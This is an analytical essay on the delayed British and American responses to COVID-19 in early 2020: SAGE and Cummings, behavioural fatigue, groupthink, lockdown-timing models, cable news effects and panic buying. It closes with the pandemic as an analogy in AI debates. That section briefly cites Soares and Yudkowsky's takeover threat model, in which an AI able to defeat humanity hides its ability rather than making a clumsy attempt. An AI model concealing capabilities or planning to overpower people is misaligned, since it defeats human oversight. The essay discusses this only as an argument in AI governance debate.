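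Cummings gained confidence by showing SAGE's papers to outsiders, among them the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Outside opinions can be evidence that a plan is bad. If each expert is three times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one, and their judgments are independent, a person who starts out 50% sure that the plan is bad should be 75% sure after one objection and 90% sure after two. Allies also make it easier to speak, and Cummings may have needed the outsiders both as evidence and as allies. He didn't need permission from the public or from most of his colleagues, several of whom asked him afterwards what on earth he was doing.

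According to the BBC, the Inquiry called him a "destabilising influence" who had added significantly to a culture of fear and distrust in Downing Street. If so, he made it harder for others to do what he regretted not doing sooner. But the criticism covers his whole time there and doesn't show that anyone kept quiet about the virus in early March because of him.

Cummings called the report a mixture of cover-ups and rewritten history, saying it played down how wrong the scientists had been. He had turned down an offer to reply to the findings before publication. The Inquiry does agree with him that the scientists were wrong to advise against an early lockdown and that the plan became untenable on 13 March. But Hallett thinks SAGE gave high-quality advice overall and puts more of the blame on the politicians.

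### Whether the public would put up with it

Officials assumed that the British public would not accept a lockdown, or a system of tracking and tracing like those in East Asia. Cummings said both assumptions were central to the official plan and completely wrong.

The second was that people would accept restrictions but tire of them. Until 14 and 15 March, Whitty and Vallance advised the government to delay restrictions until closer to the peak, and they believed the public might stop complying if restrictions began too soon, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

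Fatigue by itself is a poor reason to wait. Suppose new infections quadruple each week without restrictions and halve each week with them, and the public will tolerate only four weeks. There were 1,600 new infections last week, and the government can start now or a week from now:

| Week | New infections if restrictions cover weeks 1–4 | New infections if they cover weeks 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 6,400 |
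| 2 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 100 | 800 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 1,900 | 12,400 |

The epidemic is the same size in the fifth week either way, but waiting produces six and a half times as many infections. The example leaves out immunity, so anyone who thinks nearly everyone will eventually catch the virus can reply that the infections avoided now will happen later. The argument from fatigue therefore worked only for those who already accepted the argument about one peak or two.

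It isn't clear who was responsible for the idea of "behavioural fatigue". Hallett mentions the advice on it as an example of poor accountability, because several teams of behavioural scientists had overlapping roles. Cummings thought the field was full of charlatans, but told the MPs that he didn't mean everyone who had advised SAGE.

Most people complied with the first lockdown. That November, James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural group, and others concluded that people in all groups were highly motivated to isolate when they had to, but that the poorest were least able to. Those who broke isolation often couldn't afford to miss work. Compliance in late March doesn't prove that the public would have accepted a lockdown on 1 March, before Britain had reported a death. Cummings's evidence that people were readier than officials thought was mainly worried text messages from his and his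 colleagues' families.

The belief also influenced what scientists studied. John Edmunds, a leading disease modeller, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. It wasn't clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have.

This is close to the permission account, except that nothing suggests Edmunds was afraid of looking foolish. He was guessing what ministers would accept, while ministers and officials were guessing what the public would accept. If everyone underestimates what others would accept, an option can drop out of consideration without anyone rejecting it. In the climate survey by Geiger and colleagues, people made the same kind of mistake about their compatriots' opinions. Jeremy Hunt, who chaired one of the two committees, asked Cummings whether he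 had commissioned research to test the belief. Cummings answered that they had challenged it, but didn't mention any research.

### Groupthink

Cummings called the whole episode a classic case of groupthink. In October 2021, the two committees that had questioned him reached a similar conclusion in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*. They saw groupthink in how closely ministers and scientists had agreed on the early policy, and thought it had made Britain less open to other countries' approaches.

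The psychologist Irving Janis, who made the word "groupthink" famous in the 1970s, used it for groups whose members value agreement so highly that they stop judging their options realistically. Some members keep their doubts to themselves because they lack social permission to voice them, and the rest take their silence for agreement. In everyday use, the word also covers groups in which everybody is sincerely wrong and has no doubts to voice.

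Most of the evidence suggests that the plan's supporters were sincerely mistaken. Cummings said that when outsiders criticised the plan, insiders told each other that the critics hadn't seen all the information. People who were hiding doubts would probably have welcomed the criticism. Supporters also kept defending the plan after 14 March, when the prime minister's adviser had made abandoning it acceptable. A narrow choice of experts may have prolonged the error. Leon Danon, a member of the modelling group, told the Inquiry that people from two London institutions had dominated the group.

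Some scientists disagreed and said so, but ministers might not have known. SAGE's minutes gave a single consensus view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, said that reporting a majority view as the consensus could give an impression of groupthink. A minister who read only the minutes would have seen experts in agreement, even if nobody in the room had been afraid to speak. Whitty replied that he and Vallance also described the range of opinion in person. Hallett judged that the consensus system had worked well on balance, because it took at most two extra days and spared ministers from choosing between rival experts. She recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is.

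The clearest British case of waiting for others concerns Whitty. The Inquiry found that he "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", the policy of finding and isolating every case, and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. It called this the wrong approach, according to the BBC. In Granovetter's terms, Whitty's threshold for acting was at least one other country. WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March and Britain gave up containment the next day, so the word probably gave some permission. Waiting for it may not have delayed the change by much, because SAGE's experts didn't know how widely the virus had spread and weren't recommending a change before then either.

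### What a week cost in England

If the government had imposed the lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%, according to modelling cited by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. ITV News reported the same figure of 23,000 in June 2021, from a peer-reviewed study that grew out of work at Imperial College London.

Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England* uses much the same method as the Columbia study of American deaths, rerunning a fitted model with the lockdown a week earlier. The model divides people by age, tracks the virus through the community, care homes and hospitals, and uses data on hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys as well as deaths. It includes chance, so results vary between runs and are given as a range.

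In the December 2020 version, an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in the first wave by 57%, from 36,700 to 15,700 (95% range 8,900 to 26,800), saving between about 10,000 and 28,000 lives. The Inquiry's percentage is lower, at 48%, because its 23,000 fewer deaths are measured against a larger total of about 48,000, which presumably counts deaths differently.

Simon Wood, a statistician, disputed the estimate in The Spectator. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths to when those people had probably caught the virus, and concluded that infections were already falling before 23 March. In the Imperial model, infections rose until the lockdown. If Wood is right, the voluntary measures of 16 March had already started the decline, and the legal order contributed less to it than the model estimated.

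A rough calculation suggests that growth had at least slowed by then. If deaths are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown starts, a 48% reduction implies that infections grew only 1.9-fold in the week before 23 March. They would have been doubling about every seven days, much more slowly than in an epidemic that nobody is trying to avoid.

Wood's objection is a better argument against compulsion than against acting early. If advice was enough to make infections fall, the government could have given it a week or two sooner and saved many lives without a lockdown. The Inquiry similarly found that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It doesn't claim that either course would have reduced the UK's total deaths from the pandemic, which reached 227,000 by 2023, because too much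 else happened after the first wave.

The Imperial study found that only the lockdown consistently brought R below 1, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether. Having fewer cases doesn't by itself lower R. If voluntary measures only slow an epidemic, starting them early delays the crisis but doesn't prevent it.

But the time gained could be valuable. Suppose the virus doubles every three and a half days without precautions, and every two weeks under the voluntary measures. If the government had introduced them on 2 March instead of 16 March, there would have been a sixteenth as many infections at the start, and they would have taken eight weeks, until late April, to reach the level of 16 March. Any lockdown could have waited about six weeks longer. By the end of April, the government had raised testing from a few thousand people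 a day to roughly 100,000 tests a day by its own count.

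## What changed behaviour in March: television hosts, famous patients and official orders

It is hard to say when British infections began to fall, or why, because official advice, frightening news and the legal order all came within days of each other. American researchers separated such influences better by comparing the audiences of two television hosts, and by comparing shops on either side of a county or state line.

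### Two hosts on one channel

In early 2020, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* were the most-watched cable news programmes in the United States, with about four million viewers each. They aired back to back on Fox News, a conservative network. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues compared transcripts from 2019 in *Opinions as Facts* (2022) and found the two more alike than almost any other pair of evening programmes on Fox or its liberal rival MSNBC.

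Tucker Carlson spent much of his 28 January programme on the virus and kept returning to it throughout February, insisting it was a serious threat to the United States. Sean Hannity mentioned it in late January but not again until the end of February, when he played it down and accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, the two hosts sounded much alike.

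On 3 April, the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or over, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked when respondents had first changed any behaviour because of the virus. Hannity's viewers did so four to five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. Carlson's viewers were 11.7 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to have changed something before 1 March, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely.

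These dates come from people's memories, and those who were already worried may have preferred Carlson. To get around both problems, the researchers looked at deaths, and at a reason for watching Hannity that had nothing to do with the virus. Suppose Fox is equally popular in two towns, but people in one usually turn on the television at eight, when Carlson is on, and people in the other at nine, when Hannity is on. More people in the second town will end up watching Hannity, whatever they think about the virus. The habit matters more where Fox has more viewers, so the researchers multiplied the two:

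Z = s × f,

where s is the share of households watching television during Hannity's hour, leaving out those watching Fox, and f is Fox's share of the audience outside the two hosts' hours. The calculation also allows for s and f separately, in case either is related to the spread of the virus in some other way. An earlier version of the study, *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, used local sunset times instead.

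The researchers measured how much larger Hannity's audience was than Carlson's in each television market. In a simple comparison of counties, a difference of one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between markets, was associated with 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. The viewing-habit method gave increases of 26% by 28 March and 38% by 4 April.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Known American cases were doubling about every three days in mid-March. At that pace, an epidemic with 26% more deaths is about one day further along. The two audiences changed their behaviour about eight days apart, so to delay a county's average response by one day, roughly one resident in eight would have to switch from Carlson to Hannity. But each programme's audience was only a little over 1% of the population. For the 4% estimate, only about one resident in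 50 would have to switch, which is much easier to believe. Fox's evening viewers were old, with a median age of 68, and may have influenced their families, but both effects would have to be large to justify the 26% figure.

The timing is the best reason to believe that the hosts had some effect. The gap between the two programmes' coverage was widest in mid-February, and the gap between their viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later. The effect on cases peaked in mid-March, and the effect on deaths about two weeks after that. A lasting difference between the counties, such as worse hospitals, would not have made these gaps and effects rise and fall in that order.

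### Permission or information

This is close to a test of permission from a trusted person, because Carlson had no medical training and the main facts about the virus were public. His viewers also had a particular reason to want permission. Hannity was telling much the same audience that Democrats were exploiting the virus, so a Republican who prepared for it risked looking disloyal as well as silly, and Carlson showed viewers that they could worry about the virus and still be loyal conservatives.

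But Carlson also told his viewers that the virus was dangerous, and they probably believed him. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues offered Fox and MSNBC viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the number of COVID-19 cases on a certain date. Each viewer could choose one television clip to help them. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme over a straight news programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. People who would rely on an opinion host for a case count would probably also believe him about whether a virus was dangerous.

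The kinds of precautions people took also suggest that they weren't just waiting for permission, since nobody needs permission to wash their hands at home. In February, the changes people mentioned most were washing their hands more and keeping their distance from others, including by avoiding large events. If Carlson's viewers had lacked only permission, he should have affected visible precautions more than hidden ones, but the published comparison of the audiences doesn't separate the two kinds.

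Hannity's effect on his viewers is just as ambiguous. Like the students in the smoke experiment, they may have seen no danger, or they may have hidden their worry.

### The evening of 11 March

WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. That evening in the United States, officials called off a basketball game between the Oklahoma City Thunder and the Utah Jazz, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) then suspended its season because Utah's Rudy Gobert had tested positive. Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe in a televised address. By the time he finished, the actors Tom Hanks and Rita Wilson had revealed they had the virus, according to The Daily Beast's *Tom Hanks Getting the Coronavirus Finally Broke Us*. *There's No Sport Without Spectators* reports that the main American baseball, hockey, soccer and golf leagues and tours also postponed their seasons, and that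 college sports cancelled theirs.

Many Americans remember this as the evening when the pandemic became real. *The Coronavirus Pandemic as a Game-Changer* (Galily, 2021) attributes this to Gobert's positive test rather than Trump's announcement, but it is an opinion article and dates the test a week late.

Google searches give a better record of what caught people's attention. *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* (Husain, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) measured American searches for "coronavirus" on Google's scale, where 100 marks the busiest day. Searches stayed below 12 throughout January and most of February, and fell during the first three weeks of February even in Seattle and New York, where the virus was spreading undetected. Between 9 and 12 March they rose sharply to 99. On 11 March, the two most popular searches in the country were about Tom Hanks and the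 NBA, with more than ten million each. Coronavirus symptoms came third, with more than five million.

The surge therefore began two days before the news about Hanks and Gobert, on the day Italy extended its restrictions to the whole country. Searches had almost peaked by 12 March, while cases kept doubling for the rest of the month, so case numbers alone don't explain the searches either. People may have been reacting to that week's events, or there may just be a limit to how often people look up a virus.

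Searches surged in other countries too, without an American film star falling ill. The researchers counted the days from each country's first case until searches passed 90 on the scale. It took 52 days in the United States and 24 in Italy, but fewer than 15 in Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong. Interest in Italy therefore peaked in the last week of February, just after the government had closed the first northern towns.

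The day after Hanks's announcement, the communication researchers Jessica Gall Myrick and Jessica Fitts Willoughby surveyed 682 people. Just under 90% had heard the news, and about half of those, roughly 300 people, said it had changed their attitudes and behaviour, according to Penn State's *Tom Hanks COVID-19 diagnosis likely shaped behaviors, thoughts toward virus*. But they were explaining their own behaviour after an evening full of alarming news, and could not know what they would have done if Hanks had stayed healthy.

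Hanks's announcement provided almost no new evidence about the epidemic, because it added only two patients to the tens of thousands already known outside China. Anyone who changed their plans because of it was not responding in proportion to the facts. Hanks may have given these people permission to worry. Or they may have found a famous person's illness more persuasive than case counts, in which case the announcement changed what they believed, though not for a very good reason.

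The NBA's decision was more informative because the league was giving up a great deal of money, which suggested that its managers took the danger seriously. The decision also left fans with no games to attend, whether or not they were worried.

Trump's diagnosis in October 2020 allows a cleaner comparison because researchers were already running a survey when he announced it. *COVID-19 risk perception and hoax beliefs in the US* found no significant difference in perceived risk between people who answered before and after the news, although those on the political right became less likely to call the virus a hoax. If Hanks had more influence than the president, it was probably because many people had not yet thought much about the virus in March, while by October Americans had had seven months to form an opinion.

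### The week when "everything changed"

*Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) analysed a nationally representative survey of 5,414 American adults, conducted between 10 and 16 March, before any state had told people to stay at home. About 70% had taken at least one of nine steps to keep away from others, such as cancelling a trip or avoiding restaurants.

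The country's known cases rose from 959 to 4,632 that week. With each doubling, the share of people who had taken such a step rose by 14.3 percentage points, which adds up to about 32 points over the week. But the national count rose every day, so this increase may partly or wholly reflect other events that week, including those of 11 March.

The researchers removed the effect of national news by comparing people who answered on the same day in different states. When cases in a person's own state doubled, the share taking precautions rose by a further 3.7 points, about a quarter as much. So local evidence mattered, but most of the change seems to have come from something the whole country shared. This could have been the national case count, the reports from Italy, the events of the evening of 11 March, or seeing other people stay in.

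People's beliefs about the danger still varied widely. On average they put their chance of catching the virus within three months at 20%, but about one in five put it at zero. They put their chance of dying if infected at 14% on average, about ten times the usual estimates. People who got their news about the virus from Fox rated their risk of infection about 5 percentage points lower than those who used CNN, and were about 10 percentage points less likely to be keeping away from others. This comparison is weaker than the one between Hannity and Carlson, because the two networks' audiences differ in many other ways.

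Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 502 people on 11 March and 375 of them again about five days later. By the second survey, they thought they were more likely to catch the virus, washed their hands more, stayed at home more and were much less willing to attend events. The participants' median age was 30, and most were students.

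Among all 1,591 people surveyed, those who thought they were more likely to be infected took more precautions. The link was about as strong for hand washing, which is mostly private, as for staying at home, which friends and colleagues notice. If embarrassment had been holding worried people back, the link should have been weaker for staying at home. But both links were modest, and staying in was becoming normal by then, so the survey may have come too late to identify people who had been embarrassed in February.

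### Either side of a state line

Stay-at-home orders came after much of this change. California issued the first statewide order on 19 March, and nearly all the other states followed in the next two to three weeks, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*.

In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% from the start of March to the week of 12 April, and were already falling steeply before most of the orders took effect.

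The spread of the virus both frightened customers and led officials to issue orders, so comparing visits to businesses before and after an order can't isolate the order's effect. The researchers instead compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the river in Iowa, never had one. People in all four towns had similar news and similar reasons to be afraid. At borders like this one, visits collapsed on both sides and fell only a little further where there was an order.

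The estimated effect of an order shrinks as the calculation takes more into account:

| What the calculation allows for | Fall in visits it attributes to an order |
|---|---|
| Each business's usual number of visits | About 50% |
| The same, and deaths in the county | About 40% |
| The same, and anything else affecting the whole commuting area that week | About 7% |

Legal orders explain only about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point fall in visits. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by about as much as the orders had reduced them. The orders did shift visits from restaurants and bars to food shops, and from businesses officials classed as "nonessential" to "essential" ones.

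Customers also avoided crowds. In their working paper, Goolsbee and Syverson ranked the businesses in each industry and state by their number of visits in January, and found that the busiest fifth lost far more of their customers than quieter ones. The published version found the same pattern in trades with no online alternative, such as hairdressing. Hardly anyone would notice a customer switching from a busy hairdresser to a quiet one, so the pattern is good evidence that people really feared infection.

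Local deaths strongly influenced how much people went out. Even within one commuting area in the same week, people went out less in counties with more deaths. Taken at face value, this pattern implies that the rise in deaths could account for about half of the total fall in visits. But deaths are a late warning, because people who die of COVID-19 usually do so two to three weeks after their symptoms begin. If infections double every five days, they will multiply 7 to 18 times in that period.

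The border comparison probably understates the effect of the orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing* points out that households may take an order as a sign of how bad the outbreak is. People in Davenport would have heard about the Illinois order too, and if it made them more careful, the comparison would miss that effect. The comparison also measures only stay-at-home orders, so a place without one might still have closed its schools or bars.

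Other studies of the American economy differ on how much the rules mattered. According to *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, one study found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and those that hadn't. Another attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, but Goolsbee and Syverson note that it could not rule out that job losses had begun before the policies took effect.

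So most people who stayed away from shops did not need a legal order to do so, but they may still have influenced each other. Someone in Davenport who stopped eating out in late March may have been afraid of the virus or following their neighbours, and researchers can't tell which from phone data.

### Empty shelves

Panic buying began well before 11 March. On 29 February, shoppers at a Costco store in Oregon cleared the shelves of toilet paper, bottled water, frozen berries and black beans. Employees said the store was busier than they had ever seen it, even on Christmas Eve, and had never run out of toilet paper before. Within a few days, shoppers were doing the same in California, Seattle and Ontario. Household spending also rose early in the pandemic before falling sharply in late March, according to research cited in *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic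 recovery*.

The rush to stock up came a few days after the CDC's warning of 25 February and the Canadian health minister's advice the next day to store food and medicine. These gave people both information and official permission. But once shelves began to empty, shoppers had a reason to buy even without information about the virus or official permission. Suppose a household would pay $1 to avoid the inconvenience of buying toilet paper early, since it will use the paper anyway, and $20 to avoid running out. It should buy early if it sees more than a 5% chance that the shop will run out. Even someone who thinks the virus is harmless can expect that after seeing other people's trolleys.

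Stockpiling is a threshold process, like the riot in Granovetter's model, because each purchase makes the next shopper more likely to buy. It can spread without any change in people's embarrassment or their beliefs about the virus, so a crowded shop is poor evidence that either has changed.

By the beginning of March, full trolleys were common in some places, so stocking up there can hardly have been very embarrassing. If embarrassment had been the only obstacle to other precautions, people should have begun cancelling trips and avoiding restaurants at about the same time. Some did, but in the survey of 10–16 March, about 30% of adults still hadn't taken one such step. People can use stored toilet paper later, but they lose something when they cancel a holiday or miss a day's work. How much people had to give up therefore explains the order of their precautions better than embarrassment does.

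### An alarm or a coincidence

The events of 11 March were a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, creating common knowledge far more effectively than WHO's little-known emergency declaration in January. Nearly nine in ten people surveyed had heard Hanks's news within a day of his announcement, and anyone could safely assume that their colleagues had heard it too. Proposing to cancel a meeting was now easy because nobody had to explain why.

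But Americans would have changed their behaviour a great deal that week anyway. Italy had just shown that a rich country could lock down, and known cases were doubling about every three days. At that pace, even if people took no notice of each other, someone who waited for ten times as many cases as a neighbour did would act only about ten days later.

Many of the changes also began before 11 March, so an event that day could at most have sped them up. Shoppers had emptied the shelves by the end of February, several technology companies had sent their staff home in the first week of March, and Google searches were climbing by the 9th.

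It probably sped things up, especially public and expensive steps such as calling off a sports season, where it helps most to know that others will understand. It perhaps saved only a few days, since many people would soon have reached the same conclusion from the case numbers alone. Those days still mattered, because at the pace of mid-March, a country that acted three days sooner would have had half as many infections when it did.

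## How the episode is used in arguments about AI

People who argue about AI draw conflicting lessons from the first ten weeks of 2020. Some say a few insiders can again see something most people are dismissing. Others expect governments to mishandle AI because they mishandled the virus. Others take comfort from March, when people who had ignored the danger for weeks changed their lives within days.

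### "Think back to February 2020"

The most widely read comparison between AI and the early pandemic is an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted on X in February 2026. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views, and Lanos's *Something Big Is Happening* soon reported more than 80 million. *Fortune* published a shortened version of Shumer's essay on 11 February as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

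Shumer writes that in February 2020, anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a weird corner of the internet, and that about three weeks later the world had changed. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence is mostly from his own job, where he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find that the AI has built and tested it. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, and advises them to pay $20 a month for the best models, practise for an hour a day and build up savings.

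Shumer says he had been giving friends a "polite, cocktail-party version" because the honest one made him sound as if he had lost his mind. So he, at least, had lacked social permission to speak frankly. But he says many of his readers are calm because they tried a free chatbot in 2023 or early 2024, found it unimpressive, and still judge AI by it. An afternoon with a newer model could correct that outdated belief, and they don't need anyone else's approval to try one.

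His advice is fairly easy to justify, even for someone who doubts the forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of practice a day for six months costs a person $5,400 in time and $120 in subscriptions, and would prevent a $50,000 loss of earnings. The practice is then worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above about 11%. However, practice may not protect anyone's job.

Shumer's advice to learn AI early also differs from most of the precautions of 2020. A household with a month of food was no worse off when its neighbours bought some too, but Shumer says the advantage of learning early disappears once everyone has done it. That makes his advice more like Wei Dai's put options, which were cheap only because other investors were calm.

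### Fast models and slow companies

John Coogan, who presents the technology programme TBPN, replied at once. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that infections followed a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. If N people have caught a virus, K people could ever catch it, and r is the initial growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Growth on an S-curve stops as it approaches a limit. Coogan thinks AI has far more room to grow, because humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy. But he expects people to experience that growth as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks between them and time to adjust.

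The equation is correct, but it was no reason for calm in February 2020. When 1% of the people who can catch a virus have caught it, it still spreads at 99% of its initial rate, and far fewer than 1% had caught this one. People flattened the curve that spring by changing their behaviour, long before the virus ran out of people to infect.

Coogan's argument that AI will affect people unevenly is more convincing. Almost anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everybody. But a surgeon's patients still want a human to operate, however good AI becomes at writing software. A reader who commented on Coogan's piece called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to worry about.

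Other critics argued that companies adopt technology slowly. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, notes that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing, and that the bank Morgan Stanley needed two years to take an AI assistant from pilot to full use. In a 2026 survey of chief executives, 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return. Weeks also thinks the comparison with February 2020 makes scepticism feel like dangerous denial. This is a good objection because people also laughed at many warnings that turned out to be wrong.

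In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón similarly contrasts a virus "indifferent to human institutions" with a technology that has to get through procurement, regulation and liability rules. He adds that nobody needed a 5,000-word essay to be convinced that COVID-19 was real. That was true by April 2020, but in February Falkovich wrote "Seeing the Smoke" because many people weren't convinced.

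Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy and law, object to the mood of Shumer's essay in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a reply that borrows his title. They accuse him of urging people to become "preppers rather than creators", and fear that frightened voters will push legislators to restrict a technology that could help almost everyone. A reference to a pandemic that killed millions does frighten people, and Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. But he told readers to use AI every day, so the "preppers" charge doesn't fit his advice well.

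By September 2026, some conservative commentators were using the pandemic as a warning against alarm. *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) argues that panic over AI, like earlier panics, leads to controls that benefit elites. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) calls for pausing the panic instead of AI. This reading attributes too much of what happened in 2020 to officials. Goolsbee and Syverson found that most of the Americans who stopped visiting shops did so without a legal order.

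### Eight months later

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked how forecasts about AI had turned out (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting world events, had been among the furthest off. AI experts had done better but had also expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

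| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
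| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Shumer was therefore right that AI was improving faster than most people thought, but his critics have so far been right about the economy. California had told its residents to stay at home within three weeks of "Seeing the Smoke", whereas AI had not had a large effect on employment eight months after Shumer's essay. His forecast of one to five years could still come true, but the comparison with three weeks in 2020 was misleading.

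One of Todd's own mistakes was not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone watching case counts in 2020 would have recognized this mistake. People who get Falkovich's lily-pad puzzle wrong also ignore early doublings because the numbers are small.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) asks readers whether to believe experts who sound reasonable but have made wrong forecasts for a decade, or experts who sound insane but have been right. The choice is easy once someone has sorted the experts by how their predictions turned out, but the disputed record of the early COVID-19 bloggers shows how hard that sorting can be. Todd's method is fairer because he compared whole groups on the same questions, including questions he got wrong himself.

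### The ban that never came

In early 2021, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as a practice run for AI. In 2022 he concluded that the practice run had failed.

Soares's example was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. COVID-19 was a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows that a larger danger of the same kind is real. Soares thought such research should have been easy to ban afterwards, because public money often pays for it, only a handful of researchers care about it, and in his view it has achieved very little. Yet no worldwide ban was in sight, and governments were still funding it. Restricting AI would be far harder, because huge economic interests favour continuing and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone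 who expects governments to behave well after an AI warning shot therefore has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time.

Soares considered two answers. One was that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he found hard to understand. The other was that the advisers may have been too young and may have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for the second answer, but doubted that even senior advisers would make much difference.

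He and Yudkowsky made the argument again in 2025, in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a remote chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to stop the riskiest research, though it takes no position on whether the virus did. A note acknowledges that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work, but there was little coordination between countries.

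The supplement adds that an AI disaster might teach people the wrong lesson. An AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could answer that the world needed smarter AI to defend itself. But the supplement also argues that a shock can lead to drastic action when people in government already have a plan they want to carry out. Its example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them.

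Soares's argument is about governments' failure to work on preventing the next pandemic once the emergency had eased, rather than their delays in early 2020. Governments were slow to respond to the virus in February, but by late March many had accepted enormous costs to contain it. Social permission hardly explains the later failure, because anybody could call for a ban on dangerous research in 2021 without looking foolish. A lack of pressure explains it better. A proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from an American spending bill, and one person familiar with the episode thought too few people had worked to build public support for it.

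Some readers questioned whether anyone had really tried to get a ban. One asked which campaigns had failed. Another, who had worked on British policy during the pandemic, had found it easy to influence and was disappointed that more people weren't trying. If only a few people asked for a ban, the lack of one is weak evidence of what governments will do under real pressure.

### How much one failure proves

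A common reply to Soares is that governments are large and inconsistent, so they may fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. One reader thought this was the only viable objection, and suggested it left perhaps a 10% chance that governments would handle AI sensibly.

How much hope should be left depends on how closely the two tasks are related. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that governments could handle AI, and believes that governments unable to do so would fail to ban gain-of-function research 95% of the time. After seeing no ban, they should adjust as follows:

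| Chance that governments able to handle AI would still fail to pass the ban | Remaining confidence that they can handle AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% |

Soares's conclusion therefore requires the last row or something close to it, meaning that almost any government capable of restricting AI would also have banned this research. That isn't obvious, since a government may neglect a small research programme because no minister thinks about it, but take AI seriously as a matter of national security.

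Other cases give limited reason for optimism about AI. Readers listed chemical weapons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and the Y2K computer bug as dangers that governments had handled reasonably well. But chemical weapons were of little use against a well-equipped army, and industry could replace the ozone-damaging gases. Many states wanted nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting them and could put pressure on their allies. AI is harder to restrict because it is useful and very profitable.

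One AI researcher read the same evidence more hopefully, seeing COVID-19 partly as an example of how wary people are of new technology. Strong opposition has held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, and might hold back AI too. He acknowledged that people aren't rational enough in their opposition to target the most dangerous technologies, or they would have made gain-of-function research a priority. That research was once banned, but the ban didn't last.

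### Why the virus was the easier problem

Taiwan's early response seems to be the best argument against pessimism. If one government could act well, bad responses weren't inevitable, and the difference between an average response and a good one may not be very large. Wei Dai doubted that this offers much hope for AI, and listed ways in which COVID-19 had been easier to deal with:

- People could fairly easily understand how the virus did harm and what might stop it.
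- They had been through earlier pandemics and outbreaks, including SARS.
- Good masks for everyone and closed borders were very effective, and much cheaper than anything comparable for AI.
- The virus couldn't plan or fight back intelligently.
- AI raises every kind of political dispute that the pandemic did and several more, such as who should control AI, what values it should have, and whether AI systems have rights.

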